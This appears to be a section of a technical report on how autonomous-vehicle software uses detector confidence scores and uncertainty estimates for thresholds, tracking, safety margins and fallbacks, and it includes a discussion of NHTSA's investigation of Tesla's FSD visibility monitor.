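Correcting perception outputs needs no extra sensor. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, the simulated driving study described earlier, built its sets of possible true states from 5,000 pairs of perception outputs and true states, collected in 20 kinds of weather. The controller acts on the most dangerous state in the set. For example, if the car ahead could be between 26 and 33 m away, the controller uses 26 m. The corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

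In separate test data, the true state was in the set 91.2% of the time. GUARDIAN calculates its bounds from the perception network itself, so they cover errors that nobody has observed, as long as the pixel changes stay within the assumed ε. The learned correction doesn't limit pixel changes, but it only covers errors like those in its training data, which came from fog, rain and darkness. Suppose an attack makes a car at 30 m appear to be at 44 m. If outputs of 44 m in the training data came from cars between 41 and 47 m away, the controller will use 41 m and still follow too closely.

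## How safety monitors use and misuse the two signals

Vehicle software uses confidence scores and uncertainty estimates to delete bounding boxes, reject whole images, weight measurements in a tracker, set safety margins and trigger fallbacks. Each use needs a number with a particular meaning, so a number that suits one use can be badly wrong for another.

### Dropping low-scoring boxes

A confidence score is well suited to deleting boxes below a threshold, because the decision is about whether an object is there. This is sound only if the score is a calibrated probability of existence in the conditions where the vehicle is driving.

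The right threshold depends on the detector. Oksuz and colleagues found the threshold that gave each detector the lowest overall error on COCO, counting misses, false detections and poorly placed boxes. It was around 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and each left about six boxes per image. A threshold of 0.5 would have been too strict for ATSS and too lenient for Faster R-CNN.

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best average accuracy. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used the F1 score to set a threshold of 0.695 for a detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. With *h* hits, *m* misses and *f* false detections,

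$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + m + f}$$

so a miss counts exactly as much as a false detection. On the road, failing to brake for a pedestrian is usually far worse than braking for a shadow.

A threshold can reflect these costs instead. Suppose a box has a calibrated probability *p* of being a real obstacle in the car's path. If a missed obstacle costs *M* and needless braking costs *B*, ignoring the box costs *pM* on average and braking for it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Braking is the cheaper choice when

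$$p > \frac{B}{B + M}$$

The threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05, if a miss is 20 times as bad as needless braking, and about 0.17 if it is five times as bad.

In this invented example, a detector reports 800 boxes in the car's path over a long test drive: 100 with a score of 0.9, 50 with 0.6, 50 with 0.3, 100 with 0.1 and 500 with 0.01. The scores are perfectly calibrated, so 150 of the boxes are real obstacles. Each instance of needless braking counts as 1 unit of harm.

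| Lowest score kept | Obstacles missed | Needless braking | F1 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 0.72 | 1,210 | 310 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 0.80 | 630 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 65 | 0.77 | 365 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 155 | 0.64 | 255 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 650 | 0.32 | 650 | 650 |

F1 is highest when the monitor keeps boxes that score 0.6 or more. If each miss carries a penalty of 20, the total penalty at that threshold is about two and a half times the lowest achievable, and the car misses 30 obstacles instead of 5. Tuning a threshold on average accuracy is a misuse because it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, though nobody has decided that they are equally bad.

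The consequences of a detection error also change during a drive. Ferreira and colleagues describe research in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A planner could apply a different threshold in each situation, but only if the detector passes on low-scoring boxes with their scores instead of deleting them.

The rule is hard to apply in practice when a miss is far worse than needless braking. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.001, and few evaluations check calibration in that range. The calibration figures from Kuzucu and colleagues for boxes scored above 0.30, for example, don't show whether boxes scored 0.01 are real one time in 100 or one time in 1,000. Lowering the threshold also doesn't help when the detector produces no box for an obstacle.

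Some trackers use low-scoring boxes more selectively. *UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteTrack, a popular tracker, first matches high-scoring boxes to the objects it is already following and then tries the low-scoring ones. This makes sense because a low-scoring box where the tracker expects a pedestrian is better evidence than a low-scoring box on its own.

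### Rejecting a whole scene

A detector scores individual boxes, so a monitor that rejects whole images has to combine those scores. Oksuz and colleagues built a test called Self-Aware Object Detection, in which the detector must accept or reject each image and give calibrated scores for the boxes in the images it accepts. It should accept 45,000 images of familiar kinds of object and reject 110,000 images that contain none of the object classes from training. The test also includes copies of the familiar images with added blur, noise or fog. It penalizes the detector for rejecting mildly or moderately corrupted copies, but not severely corrupted ones.

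One method subtracts each confidence score from 1 and averages the results for the three most confident boxes. An unfamiliar image had a higher average than a familiar one about 94% of the time on everyday photographs and about 97% of the time on driving images. The results depend heavily on how the scores are combined. Adding up the values for all boxes gave only 21% for Faster R-CNN on the photographs, far worse than chance, probably because familiar images tend to have more boxes and so larger totals.

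Plain confidence also did better here than uncertainty about position. For two detectors that predict variances for their boxes, confidence scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images 94% of the time, compared with 85% to 88% for measures based on the variances. Oksuz and colleagues suggest that the classifier sees so many background regions in training that it doesn't become confident about everything.

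The best overall scores were still only 43.5% on the photographs and 44.7% on driving images. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one low component pulls it down sharply. The best detector on the photographs scored 88.9% for accepting and rejecting the right images, 41.7% for the quality of its boxes on ordinary images and 29.6% for box quality on corrupted ones. It was fairly good at deciding which images to reject, but its boxes were poor in the images it accepted.

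The test also leaves some doubt about what a rejection means. Only the familiar images contain known objects, with at least one in each. Oksuz and colleagues also chose the rejection threshold using ordinary images with the objects blacked out to imitate unfamiliar scenes. A low score may therefore mean only that the detector found nothing it recognised, which is also true of an empty road. If an attack hides a pedestrian in a scene with three clearly visible cars, the monitor still accepts the scene because the three most confident boxes are unchanged.

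### Weighting measurements in a tracker

A tracker has to decide how far to move an object when a new box disagrees with its prediction. A Kalman filter bases this on two variances. For a single distance, the update is

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - x), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)P$$

where *x* is the predicted distance, *P* its variance, *z* the measured distance and *R* the variance of the measurement error. The gain *K* is the share of the disagreement that the tracker accepts. For this to be sound, *R* must be the average squared position error of such measurements, in square metres.

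Some trackers make *R* smaller for boxes with high confidence scores. A simple rule multiplies a fixed variance by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the score. Suppose the tracker expects a car at 30 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m (*P* = 0.25), the detector places it at 32 m, and the fixed variance is 1:

| Confidence score | *R* | Gain | New distance | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 1.00 | 0.20 | 30.4 m | 0.45 m |
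| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 30.7 m | 0.41 m |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 31.7 m | 0.20 m |

If the car is really at 30 m, the wrong box, with its high score, pulls the track four times as far as it would under the fixed variance. The tracker's estimated variance also shrinks, so the true distance is about eight standard deviations from its estimate. With a score of 1, *R* is zero and the track moves all the way to the box's position. An attack that displaces a box without lowering its score would have a larger effect under this rule, much as openpilot's error increased because it used lane confidence as a planning weight.

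The rule may still improve tracking on ordinary video if high-scoring boxes tend to be placed more accurately. An engineer can check this by measuring the average squared error at each score level, and can then use those values as *R*. This would give the tracker an uncertainty estimate derived from the score, although the relation between score and error might not hold under attack.

In UTrack, Solano-Carrillo and colleagues measure *R* from the detector's boxes. Before non-maximum suppression discards the boxes that overlap the best one, UTrack calculates how much their centres, widths and heights vary. It passes these variances to the Kalman filter, and the detector needs no retraining.

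Solano-Carrillo and colleagues tested the tracker with and without the measured variances on DanceTrack, a set of videos of dancers in similar clothes who often cross paths. Using the variances raised a combined score for finding people and keeping their identities apart from 53.8 to 55.8. It also slowed the tracker from about 32 to 27 frames per second, adding roughly 6 milliseconds per frame. On MOT20, which has dozens or hundreds of pedestrians in each frame, the tracker tended to do better without the variances. The researchers suspect that people overlapped so much that the measured variances were wrong.

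This is a better use of the filter than scaling by confidence, because the variances at least describe positions. But the tracking results don't show whether the variances match the actual errors. The overlapping boxes all come from one network and one image, so an attack that moved them together could leave the variance small. The method also can't compute a variance for detectors such as YOLO26 that output a single box per object.

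### Widening safety margins

A safety margin is a distance, so it needs an uncertainty estimate in metres. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives a simple formula for the distance a robot needs to stop:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Here *v* is the speed, τ the delay before braking starts, *a* the deceleration and *m* a fixed margin. A warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, needs 0.95 m of clearance. It should keep moving only if the measured clearance, minus an allowance for uncertainty, is at least that large.

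Suppose the robot measures a clearance of 1.1 m. An allowance of 0.1 m leaves 1.0 m, so the robot may continue. An allowance of 0.3 m leaves only 0.8 m, which is too little at its current speed. The robot can then slow down by a sixth, to 1.0 m/s, instead of stopping, because at that speed it needs only 0.76 m.

The allowance is sound only if its coverage is known. If errors are normally distributed, subtracting 1.645 standard deviations from the estimated clearance leaves a 5% chance that the true clearance is smaller than the reduced estimate, compared with 16% for the single standard deviation in the openpilot remedy. Only overestimates of clearance matter, because an obstacle that is farther away than expected is not a collision risk.

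A safety margin computed directly from a confidence score isn't based on how far off the detector's position estimate might be. If the rule is 1 m multiplied by one minus the score, a box scored 0.95 gets a margin of 5 cm even if the detector has placed it half a metre too far away. Margins also apply only to obstacles that have a box, so a monitor that uses position uncertainty still needs a check for missed objects.

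### Operating conditions, unfamiliar inputs and model errors

A fallback such as an emergency stop affects the whole vehicle, so the signal that triggers it should mean that continuing is more dangerous than the fallback. The cost rule for boxes applies here too, with the harm from the fallback replacing the harm from needless braking. Because real failures are rare, even a good monitor may produce mostly false alarms. The kind of failure the monitor looks for also matters, and Dario and colleagues distinguish three tasks.

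One task is to check whether the vehicle is in the conditions its designers intended, usually with other sensors and simple rules. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car with limits on fog, rain, lighting and speed. Its method also adjusts the limits automatically using simulated drives, which can produce odd results. If the fog value in the printed rules is visibility in metres, as elsewhere in the paper, one pair of rules allows the car to drive in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km but forbids it when visibility is better.

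A second task is to recognise inputs unlike the training data, which a monitor can do before the network has processed the image. The third is to detect the network's errors from its internal features or output. Dario and colleagues put both confidence scores and uncertainty estimates in this last group. They argue that many methods presented as detectors of unfamiliar inputs belong there too, because an odd value inside the network may come from an unusual image or from an error in processing an ordinary one.

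The tasks overlap only partly. An aircraft may approach at an angle outside the approved range while the runway is still easy to see. A detector may handle an unfamiliar airport correctly and fail on an image that looks like its training data, for example when an adversarial attack has altered the image too slightly for a person to notice.

To compare the tasks, Dario and colleagues trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of runways and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. They counted an output as wrong if it contained a miss or a false detection, and required an IoU of 0.7 for a match. They added three monitors:

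- **Operating conditions:** checks the aircraft's position and orientation against a permitted landing approach.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** rejects images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges, compared with the training images.
- **Model errors:** compares values near the end of the network with the ranges recorded for correct detections in training. It does not use the confidence score.

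They report the share of all images in which the monitor rejects an error (the safety gain), accepts an error (the residual hazard) or rejects a correct output (the availability cost). The last column follows from their figures. All values are percentages:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
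| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Model errors | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of images, so about 20% of images rejected at random would also be errors. The first two monitors hardly improved on this. The model-error monitor did much better, with a similar safety gain for less than half the loss of availability. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, compared with the 41% they would have caught by rejecting as many images at random.

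Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, and combining them caught more errors than any one alone, but the paper also says that the loss of availability is still too great for a safety-critical system. The comparison is a little unfair to the monitor of operating conditions because every rejection of a correct output counts against it, even when the aircraft was outside the approved approach and the monitor worked as designed.

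With the heaviest fog added to the images, the detector was wrong on 29% of them, and the monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught 96% of those errors. But it did so by rejecting 95% of all images, including most of those the detector handled correctly. This may be acceptable if such fog is rare and the aircraft has another way to land.

The model-error monitor failed badly under heavy noise. The detector was wrong on 82% of these images, but the monitor rejected only 6% of the wrong outputs, while rejecting 46% of the correct ones. A likely reason is that the monitor, like a confidence monitor without the raw proposals, checks only the boxes the detector reports, and in heavy noise the detector often reports none.

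### Confidence as a predictor of errors

The runway comparison does not show how well confidence scores themselves predict errors. Ferreira and colleagues report that methods based on softmax confidence have shown promise in detecting new kinds of object, changed conditions and adversarial attacks, but seem to do worse at detecting model errors. They also warn that experimental results in this field conflict and that several methods did poorly when retested.

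Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, are more pessimistic about unfamiliar scenes. They regard confident mistakes there as the main limit on monitors that use only a network's output, and conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. The two surveys agree that a high score does not rule out an error, but they differ somewhat on where confidence is most useful.

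Plain confidence is a reasonable baseline for predicting errors. If a classifier's highest score is calibrated, subtracting it from 1 gives the average chance that the chosen class is wrong, which is what an error monitor needs. Judging whether an image resembles the training data is a different task, and cross-entropy training does not optimize the network for it.

Some results with detectors support using confidence as a baseline for safety monitors. When Oksuz and colleagues grouped images by their uncertainty measure, which uses only confidence scores, detection accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. In the study by Klushyn and colleagues, the visibility score provided most of the benefit of a predicted variance for separating well-placed points from badly placed ones. Neither result shows that confidence can reliably identify an individual error, but a more complicated monitor should have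 to outperform it on the same images.

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method in which a second network, ConfidNet, estimates the score that the first network gave to the true class. Suppose the first network gives "car" 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.3, and the object is a pedestrian. The true class's score of 0.3 is a much clearer sign of an error than the highest score of 0.6. The true class is unknown at run time, so ConfidNet learns from examples to predict its score. ConfidNet predicted failures better than the highest score did in both image classification and segmentation.

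All of this concerns classification errors, or at most detection errors in general, but a misplaced box can still have a high confidence score. A test of error prediction should therefore count position errors separately, using a limit in metres based on how large an error would affect the vehicle. Otherwise a monitor could do well on the test without ever detecting a misplaced box.

### An alarm with a separate bound

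One way to avoid these misuses is to use confidence only for the alarm and let a separate bound in metres determine the response:

1. An alarm monitors the detector's raw proposals for unusual drops in confidence.
2. Another component continuously calculates how near the closest obstacle could be, using a different sensor.
3. The planner brakes or steers according to that bound.
4. If the alarm sounds, the planner also stops relying on uncertainty estimates from the camera and takes cheap precautions, such as easing off the accelerator.

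Suppose an attack makes an obstacle at 30 m appear to be at 44 m, and lidar shows that nothing is closer than 29 m. At 35 mph, a car that relied on the camera would brake at 2.8 m/s² and hit the obstacle. With the lidar bound, it would brake at 4.2 m/s² and stop in time. This calculation doesn't use the size of the confidence drop. The car has to apply the bound even when no alarm sounds, because an attack can leave the confidence scores high.

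Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a bound of this kind, though without a confidence alarm. A simple lidar program runs alongside the neural networks and brakes if they miss an obstacle in the car's way. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 m, it would always detect an obstacle 0.5 m high within 40 m. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within 40 m, which limits its speed to 49 mph if it can brake at 6 m/s².

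Delay lowers the safe speed. In the driving simulation, the lidar took two measurements per second, so an obstacle could go unmeasured for up to half a second. Allowing for that delay reduces the safe speed in the example from 49 to 43 mph. Waiting for several alarms in a row before using the bound would reduce it further, which is another reason to use the bound all the time.

A bound that ignores lanes can also cause a lot of needless braking. An earlier version of the design stopped for any dangerous-looking obstacle in view. *Synergistic Simplex* uses the neural network's lane lines to brake only for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes and ignore the rest. It can also request a new route around the obstacle from the planner before braking, which takes additional time.

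Using the lane lines makes the safety program depend on a network that an attack like the dirty road patch could cause to fail. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and they prove that the original guarantee still holds when only obstacle detection fails. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles don't move towards the car and that the lidar works. If both lane and obstacle detection fail, the risk is higher than in the earlier version. In their model, with a 50% chance that each fault spreads to the next component, the chance of a system failure is 50% in the earlier version, 62.5% in the new one and 75% with no safety program.

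Estimating model uncertainty also takes more computation: with 20 dropout runs per frame, the network runs 21 times in total, counting the normal run. If the software did the extra runs only after an alarm, and 1% of frames caused one, the average load would be 1.2 times the normal load. But the computer would still need enough capacity for all 21 runs whenever an alarm sounded, or the extra runs would delay the response. If each run took 10 milliseconds and they ran one after another, the 20 extra runs would take 0.2 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s would travel 4 m before the estimate was ready.

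## What standards and regulators ask of perception monitors

Engineers who build an alarm or a bound into a vehicle also have to show that it is reliable enough. Standards and laws set out a process for doing this but few numerical targets.

### Standards, guidance and binding law

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. It excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under separate cybersecurity standards. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, from their training data to monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full ISO standard.

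Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. They leave developers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria, so neither contains a pass mark for calibration or coverage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) is also guidance. It advises developers to define a system's operating conditions and monitor whether the system stays within them, but it doesn't set a general pass mark either.

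The EU AI Act is binding and has been in force since August 2024. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to resist attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. Providers must state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no specific level, and a provider could state a detector's average precision without checking the coverage of its position estimates.

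Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft. They remain under their own safety legislation, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under that legislation.

### Tesla's visibility monitor

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether a monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) works. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and it uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla added the monitor, a "degradation detection system", when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

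NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which opened the analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD's camera monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found further crashes in which the monitor missed the problem or warned too late. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

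The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began work on an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA has concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one.

Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails. That would require knowing how many times FSD encountered fog, dust or glare without crashing, and how often it gave a timely warning on those occasions. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

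Tesla's defence of the system is only partly public. In April 2025 it said a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that cameras had become so good that adding ordinary radar made the system less safe. He conceded that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the choice.

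Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that disclosing the marked parts of its first response would help competitors and let hostile parties damage its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version. Outsiders therefore can't check NHTSA's description of the failures against Tesla's measurements.

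On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. That may be right, but the document isn't public and its title is weak evidence of what it contains.

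Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on alert thresholds, false alarms and the timing of alerts in each crash. As of 5 December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation, and it was not publicly known whether Tesla had met the later deadline.

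The case is about glare, fog and airborne dust. None of the nine crashes involved a known attack, so they provide little evidence of whether the monitor would detect one. It is unclear whether the monitor uses the detector's confidence scores. NHTSA asks how the system identifies an obscured view, and gives "confidence scores" and sensor status as examples. It also asks what "confidence value" triggers each alert, but this value could come from a separate network trained to recognise poor visibility. NHTSA's requests for the training data and cutoff points of two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", would be consistent with that design.

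### How early a warning has to come

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time for a response. Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, and the driver needs a time *t* to react and then brakes with deceleration *a*. Dividing the stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, by *v* gives the latest useful moment for a warning, as a time before the car would reach the obstacle at its original speed:

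$$t_{\text{warning}} = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

Assuming the 2.5-second reaction time from the lane-centering study and firm braking at 6 m/s², a driver needs 3.8 seconds of warning, or 59 m, to stop from 35 mph, and 5.1 seconds, or 160 m, to stop from 70 mph. If the alert comes one second before impact at 70 mph, the car hits the obstacle before the driver begins to brake. Even if the car braked by itself as soon as the alert sounded, it would still hit the obstacle at about 55 mph.

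Fog makes the timing harder. If the cameras can see only 100 m ahead and the driver has to do the braking, a car at 70 mph is already too close to stop when a stationary lorry comes into view. The monitor therefore has to respond to the loss of visibility, before any obstacle appears. A drop in an object's confidence score would come too late, because the detector has no box for the lorry until it is within 100 m. A driver with the same reaction time could stop within that distance only if the car had slowed to about 51 mph.

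NHTSA asks Tesla to divide the delay into stages: from when an obscured area first comes into view to when the system detects it, from detection to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement. This breakdown is useful because each delay has a different remedy. A slow detector may need better training, while a system that detects fog promptly but warns the driver late may only need a different rule. For each crash, NHTSA also requests the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and asks whether any alerts were "non-driver facing", meaning the driver would not have received them.

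How an alert looks and sounds also affects the driver's reaction time. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is watching the road could easily take longer to notice a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and for any studies of the effect on safety. It has also asked how Tesla reduced false detections that led to needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how many real problems the monitor caught. The monitor may now miss more of them, but Tesla's figures aren't public.

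The calculation also assumes that somebody is ready to respond. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a Tesla that struck a parked patrol car at a closed section of a California freeway in October 2026. The driver reportedly told investigators about being asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash. If a driver is asleep, a five-second warning may be no better than a one-second warning, so safety would depend on what the car does without the driver.

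### Evidence for a safety argument

A safety argument is a documented case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A developer who relies on both a confidence alarm and an uncertainty estimate needs different evidence for each. The last column compares this with what NHTSA has requested from Tesla:

| Evidence | Confidence alarm | Uncertainty estimate in metres | Requested by NHTSA? |
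|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of dangerous episodes without a timely alarm | Share of dangerous position errors outside the interval, with undetected objects counted separately | Yes, as counts for the visibility monitor |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour of ordinary driving | Needless braking per hour caused by intervals that are too wide | Yes, as counts |
| Warning time | Time left for the fallback when the alarm sounds | Delay before the interval widens as conditions get worse | Yes, for alerts |
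| Results by operating condition | Calibration and miss rate in each condition | Coverage and width in each condition | Partly: detection range and speed accuracy |
| Behaviour under a stated attack strength | Misses and false alarms caused by an adaptive attacker | Coverage and largest error in metres | No |

NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the accuracy of its relative-speed measurements. It also asks for the threshold on the confidence value. It doesn't ask for evidence that this value is calibrated, for the error in an object's position, or for the coverage of any interval around that position.

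Miss rates have to account for warning time. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 90 out of 100 episodes of dense fog, but 30 of those alarms come too late for the driver to stop. Counting true positives gives a detection rate of 90%, but only 60% of episodes have a useful warning. NHTSA has asked for true-positive counts and alarm delays, but separately. Calculating the share of episodes with a useful warning requires the delay for each episode, not just the average.

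Showing that a monitor rarely fails takes a lot of data. If a monitor misses none of *n* independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/*n*, so a claim of less than 1% requires about 300 episodes without a miss. Frames from the same bank of fog aren't independent, so 300 of them don't count as 300 episodes. A developer who makes the claim separately for fog, smoke, dust and glare needs about 1,200 episodes in total. The same rule applies to false alarms, so 300 hours of driving without one would support a claim of fewer than one per 100 hours. Because dense fog is rare, developers will probably simulate some of the episodes, and they then have to show that the simulated fog affects the cameras as real fog does.

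Measuring coverage also requires enough cases in each condition. If the true coverage is 95%, a test on 100 independent cases will typically measure it to within about four percentage points, and a test on 1,000 to within about 1.4. Pooling the conditions would make the average more precise, but it could hide poor coverage in fog.

For attacks, the developer has to state what the attacker may change, such as the area of a patch, and whether the attacker knows the monitor. The attacker's knowledge of the monitor can change the result completely, as it did in the batch tests by Zhou and colleagues. The developer should also give the largest position error and vehicle deviation that occurred before the fallback took effect.

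These results apply to one version of the software. Tesla can update the monitor over the air, and a new camera-processing method could change the images that both the detector and the monitor receive. NHTSA therefore asks which software version was running in each crash and whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's cutoffs because of photon counting. If the images changed but the cutoffs didn't, the old miss and false-alarm rates may no longer apply, and the developer would have to measure them again.
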